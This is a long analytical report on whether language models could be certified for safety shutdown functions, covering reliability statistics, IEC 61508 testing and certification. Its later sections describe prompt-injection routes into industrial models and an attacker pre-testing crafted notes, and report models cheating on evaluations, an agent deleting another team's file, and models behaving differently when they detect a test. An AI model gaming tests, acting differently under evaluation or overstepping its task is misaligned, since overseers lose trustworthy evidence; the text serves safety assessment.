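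Slow answers are a general problem. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, calls real-time response the dominant practical constraint. But smaller models on local computers can be much faster. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) ran three Llama 3 models 300 times each on a workstation. The slowest response took 186 milliseconds for the one-billion-parameter model, 250 milliseconds for the eight-billion-parameter model and 613 milliseconds for the 70-billion-parameter model.

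The longest measured time is not a guaranteed limit, since 300 runs could easily miss a delay that occurs once in a thousand. Current benchmarks do little to establish such a limit. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) normally reports the time within which a system finishes 99.9% of its tasks, but for Llama 3.1 8B it reports the time for only 90%, because it classifies that model's task as not safety-critical.

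Language models fail to guarantee a response time because of how they are used in practice, and a firm limit seems achievable for a model on its own computer. The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on the length of the text and hardly at all on its meaning. If the vessel's owner limits the length of the notes and restricts the model to a one-word answer without written reasoning, engineers can analyse the worst case much as they would for other software. A conventional timer could close the valve if the answer came too late.

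### Configuration control

A private copy of a language model can meet most of the SIL 1 rules on versions and changes. The owner has to record the weights, the prompt, the software that runs the model, the type of processor and the settings that determine the order of the calculations. A customer who rents an online model cannot control all of these, so the failure there comes from how the model is used and accessed.

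The impact analysis before each change is more difficult. A programmer who changes the pressure limit can list the modules that use it, but no such list exists for a model's weights. Feakins and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which further training on seemingly harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, changed a model's behaviour in unintended ways. After any change to the weights, the owner would have to assume that every answer might be different and repeat all the tests. That is expensive but allowed, so failing the impact analysis in principle does not have to prevent certification.

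### When one company trains the model and another must assure it

An assessor also needs evidence that competent people developed the software under a plan and kept records. For a language model, two companies have to provide this evidence. Feakins and colleagues distinguish "upstream" assurance, which concerns the general-purpose model, from "downstream" assurance, which concerns its use in a particular product. The downstream company knows the vessel but has no control over the training data and methods, which the upstream company chooses without knowing about the vessel.

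Carmakers used to have enough influence to require the supplier of a purpose-built learned component to document every step from data collection to testing. A company that buys access to a general-purpose model usually gets the finished product and little technical information. It can run more tests on a model with published weights, but it cannot learn from the weights how the developers selected the data or why they made particular decisions.

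The clearest failure of access concerns the upstream company's training records. The company could solve part of it by letting an assessor inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. But the records would describe training on an enormous collection of text for general use. They would not contain a safety requirement for the vessel, because nobody had written one at the time.

The refusal to stop shows how the two sides can conflict. Companies train models to decline some requests, which can prevent harm in a public chatbot but block a safety action in a car. One measure that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for keeping AI in line with human intentions is to specify the desired values, which for a language model usually means putting an instruction in the prompt. Feakins and colleagues report early success with such instructions in other settings but consider them untested in safety-critical use.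 Other measures, such as training a model on human feedback, are expensive and mostly controlled by the upstream company.

The downstream company can compensate with its own tests and monitoring during operation. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that certification rules would have to change before evidence gathered during operation could properly complement traditional evidence.

### Class II or Class III?

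The choice between the two classes depends on whether adequate methods exist to demonstrate the properties the model needs. Being a neural network does not by itself determine a model's class. TR 5469 places in Class II two worked examples in which neural networks form part of a safety function: a car's camera system that detects pedestrians and a warehouse robot that stops when something gets too close.

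In the car example, the developers specify the data because they cannot fully specify what counts as a pedestrian. They decide how many pictures they need and which roads and weather conditions the pictures must cover. Two people might label each picture independently, with a third checking a random 10% of them. An assessor can examine both the data requirements and the labelling process.

The buyer of a general-purpose language model cannot offer the same evidence. The buyer did not select the training data, cannot show how the training addressed each hazard, and has no accepted limit on how much the model's output may change with the wording of its input. Such a model is in Class III for the vessel's shutdown.

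A supplier could object that TR 5469 does not define how good a method must be. Its examples include general items such as test plans and measures of data coverage, and the supplier could draw up a similar list for a language model. An assessor might accept the list, since the report is not binding. However, Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations treat even non-binding documents of this kind as a guide to what the profession considers good practice. After an accident, the supplier would have to explain why a list of tests was enough when the data and training were largely unknown.

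A small model fine-tuned for one task, or trained further on examples of that task, has a better case for certification. Its owner can keep a fixed copy, limit its response time and document the additional training. If the model can give only two answers, every test has a clear result once experts have agreed on the right one. But the original training, which the owner may know little about, still affects how the model processes a note. Developers could instead train a small model entirely on documented plant records, but it would lack some of the general knowledge of language that made the fine-tuned model attractive.

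Restricting the output does not make the answers correct. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, asked four models with 7 to 24 billion parameters to allow or deny commands to industrial machines. For example, setting a machine's speed to 100 revolutions a minute is safe only when nothing interrupts the light beam that guards the machine. The researchers built 15 pairs of cases in which the same command needed opposite answers, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right.

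Without the state of the machine, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart. When the researchers supplied the state and the rules, the best model solved 13 of the 15 pairs and the others solved 11, 4 and 0. A conventional program that applied the rules solved all 15, as expected, because the same rules had defined the right answers. The models had no special training for this task, and 15 pairs are too few to estimate reliability. But the results show that the specification must include everything the model needs to know, and that a model can fail even with that information.

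A small, fine-tuned model with two possible answers could therefore reach Class II for a narrow task if its developers can define the range of notes, account for its training and show that harmless changes in wording rarely alter the answer. They would need to specify how rarely. For the vessel, the logic may fail on no more than one demand in 250. Nobody can derive the model's error rate from its weights, so the developers would have to estimate it from tests.

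## Could testing show that a model fails rarely enough?

A function that acts as rarely as the vessel's shutdown needs surprisingly few tests. The logic is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 250, and 750 tests without a failure would be enough to show that it stays within that limit, provided the tests meet certain conditions. In the example with operators' notes, a demand is a note that describes a dangerous leak, and the model fails if it answers "open".

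### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of demands, and each test is an independent draw from the demands it will meet in service. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a model at the limit, or worse, to have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

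The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the PFD is below about 3 ÷ n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.7 if one test fails and 6.3 if two fail.

| PFD to demonstrate | Where it applies | Tests if none fails | Tests if one fails | Tests if two fail |
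|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Weakest SIL 1 | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| 0.02 | The vessel's whole shutdown | 150 | 240 | 315 |
| 0.01 | Weakest SIL 2 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.004 | The logic of the vessel's shutdown | 750 | 1,190 | 1,570 |
| 0.001 | Weakest SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 0.0001 | Weakest SIL 4 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

If one of the 750 tests fails, the testers can only claim a PFD below 0.0063, or one in 158, which is not good enough. They could continue to 1,190 tests and accept the model if there are no more failures. But a model exactly at the limit could then pass either with no failures in the first 750 tests or with one failure there and none in the next 440, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%. To keep the chance at 5%, the testers would have to fix the stopping rule in advance and plan for more tests.

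A model that meets the requirement can also fail the trial. A model with a PFD of 0.001, a quarter of the vessel's limit, has a 53% chance of at least one failure in 750 tests. At a PFD of 0.0001, the chance drops to 7%. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a model with a PFD many times lower than the limit.

### Functions that act all the time

For a function in continuous use, the chance of running for t hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour. The same reasoning gives a required test length of t ≈ 3 ÷ λ hours.

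| Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (weakest SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ (weakest SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (weakest SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (strict end of SIL 4) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred units running in parallel would complete the first row in four months, if each met different situations. No practical amount of testing would complete the last row, whose failure rate is close to what aircraft makers need. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

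The two NASA researchers also examined a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model. Engineers repair each fault as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve to predict the rate after the latest repair. For one experimental program, the predicted rate reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would have taken 340,000 years.

Their result depends on how often the system has to make a decision. They calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They set such slow systems aside because engineers do not usually class them as real-time systems. The vessel's shutdown is needed even less often, once in ten years. So for rarely needed functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2, it is practical to run enough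 tests, and the main question is whether each test is valid evidence.

### What IEC 61508 permits

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 includes the zero-failure rule. In the 2000 edition, the annex gives initial guidelines for existing software, such as operating systems and compilers, and limits their use to people competent in statistics. For 95% confidence, its table lists 300 failure-free demands at SIL 1, 3,000 at SIL 2, 30,000 at SIL 3 and 300,000 at SIL 4. For continuous functions, it lists 3 million hours at SIL 1 and 3 billion at SIL 4.

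These numbers are ten times those needed for the weakest PFD or rate in each band, because IEC bases them on the strictest value. A PFD just under 0.1 is enough for SIL 1, and 30 tests would demonstrate it, but the annex also requires more than 100 tests whatever the target. For the vessel, the 750 tests for the logic already exceed IEC's 300.

Annex D allows a supplier to use operating experience to supplement or replace tests. The supplier can combine experience from several sites if all of them run the same version on similar inputs and report failures reliably. The annex also allows software built for SIL 1 to move up to SIL 2 after enough successful operation.

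*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 3 of the 2010 edition highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, even though Part 7 says that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. For the third edition, which is not yet out, IEC has revised Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use".

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, proposes including learned components in the failure calculation, which normally leaves software out. A model's errors would count as random failures, under the same limit as hardware failures. On the vessel, if the computer's hardware uses 0.001 of the 0.004 allowed for the logic, the model has 0.003 left and needs 1,000 failure-free tests.

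Braband and Schäbe think a record of success will usually not be enough. In their experience, suppliers struggle to gather the 3 million failure-free hours needed for SIL 1, so an assessor has to analyse the model itself. That objection is much weaker for a low-demand function, where the supplier needs only hundreds of demands. Even if the model passes those tests, the supplier still has to provide all the other evidence the standard requires.

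### When a passed test counts

The rule assumes that testers draw the demands from real use. At one demand every ten years, a single plant would need 7,500 years to produce 750 demands, and a hundred similar plants would need 75 years. The testers would therefore have to collect old incident reports or write notes themselves. Both sources can mislead, because someone who already knows a leak occurred will probably describe it more clearly than an operator who is only puzzled by a smell.

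Suppose that one dangerous note in fifty mentions only a smell, that the model misses all of these, and that the test set contains none. The model passes all 750 tests, yet its real PFD is 0.02, five times the limit for the logic.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports an example of such a gap. Answering directly, without tools, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, almost 16,000 products. It then got 127 × 82 wrong, giving 10,314 instead of 10,414. A tester who had drawn numbers only from the first range would have claimed a PFD below 0.0002, but the claim would have been valid only within that range.

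For simple sensors, testers can avoid the problem by covering the whole range evenly. Annex D gives the example of a shutdown that depends on two variables. Checking its limits to within 1% for each variable takes 10,000 tests, and every further variable multiplies that number by 100. Text has far too many dimensions for this, so testers depend on a good sample. Random sampling also gives them little information about how the model handles notes written to deceive it.

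Tests of a language model can easily fail to be independent. A frozen model with repeatable calculations gives the same answer to the same note every time, so 750 runs of one note amount to one test. Rewording the note helps only in part. If testers word each of 75 incidents in ten ways, and the ten versions always succeed or fail together, they have 75 tests and can claim only a PFD below 0.04. In an example in Annex D, a program has run at least 7.5 million times, but only one run in a hundred counts. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

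Someone also has to know the right answers. At five minutes a note, an engineer could judge 750 notes in only about 63 hours. If the engineer overlooks one wrong answer in ten at random, running 833 tests instead of 750 makes up for it. But no number of tests will reveal an error that the engineer and the model both make. An engineer who believes that a faint smell near the inlet valve is harmless will mark that answer correct every time the model gives it. Using a second language model as the judge could introduce the same problem if both models were trained on similar text.

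The last condition is that the model and everything else that shapes its answers stay the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use. After a change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow, developers must retest whatever the change affects. Even the wording of the instruction can matter. Sato gave the model Qwen2.5-14B the same multiplications with five different prompts. It made no errors up to 26 with one prompt and up to 43 with another.

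An earlier version's safety record may be weak evidence that a new version is safe, though developers may hope to rely on it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a typical argument: two earlier versions of a language model ran safely for over a year, the new one does at least as well on the safety benchmarks, and so the new one is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example from self-driving cars. One version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor was 80% confident that the next version was safer. On cautious assumptions, the new version still needed about 69 million fatality-free miles of its own to support the required claim.

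Unchanged software can fail when its surroundings change. Ariane 4, a European rocket, had 113 successful launches. Its successor reused some of its guidance software but flew a different path, and was lost on its first flight in 1996 when a number grew too large for that software to handle. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), the change of environment would have invalidated any argument from operating experience. A language model that reads staff notes could have a smaller version of this problem when a new shift starts using abbreviations.

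With 750 tests, it is practical to start again after each change to the model, but the notes must be new. If developers adjust the model until it passes a fixed set, that set has become training material. Even with new notes, if a company tries 20 versions whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An assessor would therefore need to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

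### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually has some evidence before testing begins, and a good development record might justify fewer tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much such evidence can reduce the testing needed. It uses Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as test results arrive. The starting probabilities are called the prior.

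For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). The system therefore has only an even chance of running as long again without failure. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion such hours.

The formula gives discouraging results for aircraft but quite favorable ones for the vessel, which will face about three demands in thirty years. After 750 successful test demands, the chance of handling the next three is 99.6% (750 ÷ 753). That holds only if the tests closely resemble those three demands.

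Littlewood and Strigini then considered other kinds of evidence. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, an assessor with no other knowledge should put the next one's chance of success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, but this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure that similarity. Formal proofs help, but they can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the product and its environment that may not match reality. Combining several kinds of good evidence raises confidence, but not nearly enough to meet the strictest requirements.

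Other writers have often said that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0001. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the judge of the answers can be trusted, and the same is true for a language model.

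Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which few assessors can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% probability that the PFD is below 0.001. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show what this caution costs. Their software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands:

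| Failures seen in testing | Demands needed with a uniform prior | Demands needed with the worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

A uniform prior treats every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The worst-case prior gives three ranges of PFD the same probabilities as the uniform prior does, but assumes the least favourable values within each range. The software is the same in both columns, but when no failures occur, the worst-case prior requires ten times as many tests.

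After a failure in this example, no number of further successes can support the claim unless the assessor has some confidence that the PFD is below about 0.0002. Without that confidence, the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs always remains too unreliable. Salako and Muhammad also cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after repairing a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair achieved nothing than to start afresh. For a retrained language model, an assessor would also have reason to distrust the successes from before retraining.

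A strong prior usually rests on evidence such as long operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and a good development process. A plant that buys a general-purpose model has little of this evidence. The model has a long operating record, but most of it consists of conversations unrelated to gas leaks.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a more gradual approach, using aircraft as an example. Development work gives some confidence that the software has no faults, and flight tests add enough to justify flying a small fleet for six months. Each failure-free period then supports flying more aircraft in the next. A plant owner could introduce a model just as gradually, but could not rely on the same initial confidence, because it would be hard to argue that a model that reads free text has no faults.

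### How reliable language models are in repeated tests

Most published tests run each question once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 research problems that required web searches and files, and 26 customer service cases. The researchers switched off random word choice where possible.

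The researchers scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, and many models remained sensitive to the wording.

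More recently, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reported that across 50 repeated tasks, the score changed between runs on 18% of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-Sol and 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. These rates are also unstable. In another campaign with the same configuration and 87 tasks, including these 50, Sonnet's score changed on only 25%.

A rate of variation can be compared only roughly with a PFD. If a system fails at random on one demand in ten, the SIL 1 limit, two runs of the same task will give different results 18% of the time. At the vessel's limit of one in 250, they will differ 0.8% of the time. By that measure, GPT-Sol is near the SIL 1 limit and far from meeting the vessel's. The comparison is harsh, though, because these tasks take many steps, while the model on the vessel only has to choose between two words.

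Making the model's calculations repeatable would remove most of this variation but would not make the model more accurate. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that earlier studies found only a weak correlation between consistency and correctness.

Sensitivity to wording is therefore more relevant to the vessel than variation between identical runs. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos and similar changes reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5%. If the model made no other mistakes and every note contained such changes, its PFD would be about 0.065, which is within SIL 1 but sixteen times the limit for the vessel's logic. A model fine-tuned on operators' notes might do much better. The owner could find out whether a model is this bad by testing it on 50 notes, because a model with a PFD of 0.065 would have a 97%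 chance of failing at least once.

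## What if the model can be manipulated, or behaves differently under test?

Suppose a fine-tuned model misjudges only one dangerous note in 2,000, which is much better than the vessel's shutdown requires. If the model is frozen and always gives the same answer to the same note, its PFD of 0.0005 is the share of dangerous notes in service that it gets wrong. The randomness comes from the operators' wording, because they write down what they saw or smelled without knowing which wordings confuse the model.

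Someone who wants the inlet valve to stay open has a reason to look for wording that the model misjudges. Once they find one, they can use it every time, so it hardly matters that such wordings are rare. A relief valve is less exposed to this kind of attack. It may stick on one demand in a hundred, but nobody can make it stick by choosing the gas pressure, and a saboteur would have to go to the vessel with tools.

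### What an attacker does to the failure probability

To include attacks, the calculation has to separate ordinary demands from those with crafted input:

overall failure probability = (1 − q) × p + q × s

Here p is the failure probability on ordinary demands, q is the share of demands with crafted input, and s is the attacker's success rate on those demands. With p = 0.0005, q = 0.01 and s = 0.5, the overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.0055. Crafted input on one demand in a hundred moves the model from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band, and attacks cause about 90% of its failures.

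In the table, p is fixed at 0.0005 and the other two vary. A success rate of 0.03 is close to what OpenAI has published for recent models.

| Share of demands with crafted input (q) | Attacker succeeds 3% of the time | Attacker succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 (SIL 3 band) | 0.0005 (SIL 3 band) |
| 0.01 | 0.0008 (SIL 3 band) | 0.0055 (SIL 2 band) |
| 0.1 | 0.0035 (SIL 2 band) | 0.05 (SIL 1 band) |
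| 1 | 0.03 (no valid level) | 0.5 (no valid level) |

Nobody can measure q. The vessel's shutdown logic is allowed to fail on 0.004 of demands, so with s = 0.5 the owner could tolerate crafted input on about one demand in 143. At one demand every ten years, that is one attack in 1,430 years. No plant has records that could support such a figure, and a past without attacks is little guide to the risk after an employee is dismissed or a war starts.

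In the last row, the attacker also causes the demand, for instance by breaking into the control system and shutting the outlet valve while hostile text is already in the log. Every such demand comes with crafted input, so q is 1 and the ordinary failure probability drops out of the calculation. A PFD of 0.03 would normally count as SIL 1, but here it depends on an attacker who can keep practising. The rest of the risk calculation fails too, because it assumed 0.1 overpressure events a year and the attacker now decides how often they occur. With one attack a year and s = 0.5, the relief valve would be the main protection left, and the vessel would burst 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 times a year, which is 250 times the tolerable frequency.

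An attacker could also make the model answer "close" when nothing is wrong. On the vessel this only stops production, although operators who see too many false shutdowns may switch the function off. In a car, an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can kill people.

### How hostile text reaches a model

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its operator. In a direct injection, the person using the model types the text. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines an indirect injection as one where the instructions are inside content that the model retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or the output of another program.

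The attack is possible because a language model receives both the owner's instructions and the operator's note as text. Developers train models to prioritize the owner's instructions, but this is a learned tendency, so it can fail. A conventional shutdown program cannot be attacked this way through its pressure input, because it compares the number with 2.6 and no value can change that comparison.

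A plain lie, such as a note saying the smell has gone when it hasn't, would also fool an experienced engineer, and the owner can treat it like a false sensor reading. With prompt injection, the model may follow an instruction that the engineer would ignore or find absurd, so human experience is a poor guide to which notes are dangerous.

A plant or vehicle offers several ways in:

| Channel | What the model might read | Who could put text there |
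|---|---|---|
| Logs | Shift notes, alarm messages, error reports | Staff, contractors, and any device that writes to the log |
| Tags | Names and descriptions of sensors and valves | Whoever configures the equipment, including suppliers |
| Documents | Manuals, work orders, emails, web pages | Suppliers, customers and strangers |
| Speech | Voice commands and radio calls, converted to text | Anyone within range of a microphone |
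| Signs | Words in a camera picture | Anyone who can put up a sign beside the road or the plant |

Several of these people need no password. A contractor who fills in a work order is doing exactly what the system allows.

### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish success rates for attacks on their own models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI generated direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find them. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October results for a newer model. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's February 2026 system card.

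| Model | Kind of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | While operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
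| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 57.1% |

The two companies used different tests, so readers cannot use the table to rank their models. In the table, the same Claude model resisted every attack in one environment but failed to resist in most cases in another, which shows how much the setting matters. An assessor would need tests in the vessel's exact setting.

Outsiders have found a similar spread. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. In a November 2026 contest, the rate ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard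 Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan's contests also include attempts to get forbidden content out of a model, so that range doesn't measure prompt injection alone.

None of these percentages should be used as s in the formula. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's rates count successful attempts in its own test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use. With a copy of the model, an attacker can try thousands of notes elsewhere and bring only the one that works onto the vessel. Against a frozen, repeatable model, that note will work every time the rest of the input is the same, so s is close to 1.

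With Claude, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 79% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 79% after eight. The difference suggests that some targets gave way early and others resisted nearly every attempt. The average success rate doesn't show which targets were which, and the owner of a vessel needs to know which kind that vessel is.

Keeping a model's weights secret helps prevent manipulation, but not reliably. The competition produced 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model with published weights, and on none of the closed models. Other attack strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

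### What the defences can do

Developers can train a model on attacks, as OpenAI does. They can also add filters that look for hostile text before the model reads it or check what the model is about to do. For Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards cut attackers' success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter. That reduction is useful for an office assistant but far from enough for a safety function. Attackers can also adapt to a defence once they know how it works.

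A stronger approach changes the design around the model. In CaMeL-family systems, conventional software fixes the permitted steps before any model reads outside text, so hostile text cannot add a step. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers a version that James Peters-Gill and colleagues developed for several cooperating models. On one benchmark, no attack succeeded. On another, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system with separate safeguards for each model.

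This kind of design works well when the attacker wants something outside the task, such as making an email assistant send a file to a stranger. The vessel's software already prevents this by discarding every answer except "open" and "close". But the attacker here wants one of those two answers at the wrong moment. The note has to influence the model's choice for the model to do its job, and no barrier can block only the harmful influence.

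Defences also conflict with the rules on changes. Security teams expect to update a model when someone publishes a new attack. For the vessel, every update would require another impact analysis and 750 more tests with new notes. If the owner leaves the model unchanged for fifteen years, the test evidence stays valid for failures that occur by chance, but attackers have all that time to look for weaknesses in the same model.

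### Why a network barrier does not help

Functional safety standards leave deliberate attacks mostly to other standards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires the hazard analysis to consider reasonably foreseeable malicious action, and refers readers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance. Under IEC 62443, an owner divides the plant into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 against skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources.

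The security levels in IEC 62443 look like SILs but have no probabilities attached, so an analyst cannot get a value for q or s from knowing that a zone is at level 3. In an ordinary plant, security and safety can still be handled separately. The security measures are supposed to keep attackers away from the safety equipment, in effect keeping q near zero, and the safety engineers then calculate as if failures happened only by chance.

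Much of that protection does not stop attacks through the notes a model reads. A firewall checks where a message comes from and what kind of traffic it is. Encryption protects the message in transit, and a digital signature shows who sent it and that nobody has altered it since. A hostile note from a contractor's own account passes all these checks because it is a genuine note from an authorised person in the right place.

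IEC 62443 also requires a control system to validate the form and content of inputs that affect its actions. A few lines of code can reject any pressure reading outside 0 to 10 bar. Code can also check a note's length and character set, but judging its content requires understanding the text. The owner would need a second language model for that, and the same hostile note might deceive both.

### What governments advise

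The most direct official statement is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies published, representing seven countries in total. The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) environments, where computers control physical equipment. By safety it means functional safety.

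The agencies base their conclusion on reliability, without counting deliberate manipulation. Language models can invent plausible but false information, and they may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone. The agencies list prompt injection separately, among security risks that can affect functional safety.

The guidance is voluntary, and "almost certainly" allows for exceptions. It gives no failure rates and does not discuss SILs, so it cannot show whether a narrow, fine-tuned model could meet SIL 1. However, it notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

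CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the network. That works for a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance. A model that is part of the shutdown function has to send a command to the inlet valve, so the owner would have to give up this protection where the consequences are worst. The agencies also want people involved wherever AI takes active control, and conventional automation or manual operation to fall back on if the AI fails. The fallback raises the question of whether a conventional guard could take over the safety function.

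### Models that behave differently under test

Test evidence can also be unreliable without an attacker. The zero-failure rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does on real demands, but some recent models cheat on tests or change their behaviour when the input suggests that they are being tested.

Cheating here means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it is a known side effect of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results and may reward an unintended solution. In Gray Swan's December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes an agent that had to free up space in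 a shared store and deleted a large file another team was still using. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that cheating can make a result invalid.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such behaviour is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings. That seems right for an agent with broad access to a plant's computers. The model on the vessel has much less opportunity to cheat, because it only reads one note and gives one word, and it has no access to files it could delete or to a scoring program. A cheating rate from Gray Swan's 25 scenarios therefore cannot serve as an estimate of its PFD.

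A change in behaviour under test is harder to dismiss, because the model only has to detect a difference between test notes and real ones. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described there as very tentative, in which a line was added to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model on the vessel misjudged notes five times as often in service as under test, 750 passed tests would support a PFD of 0.02 instead of 0.004. The owner could compensate by running five times as many tests, but nobody would know that the factor was five.

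Some large models often show signs of recognising a test without being told it is one. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, saw such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, as Forkast reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more of them in the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that notices a test may still give the same answer, so neither finding shows that a model would judge a gas leak differently during a test.

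The stated purpose of a task might also affect how well a model does it. A prompt that calls the notes "test cases" could produce different answers from one that calls them "operator reports".

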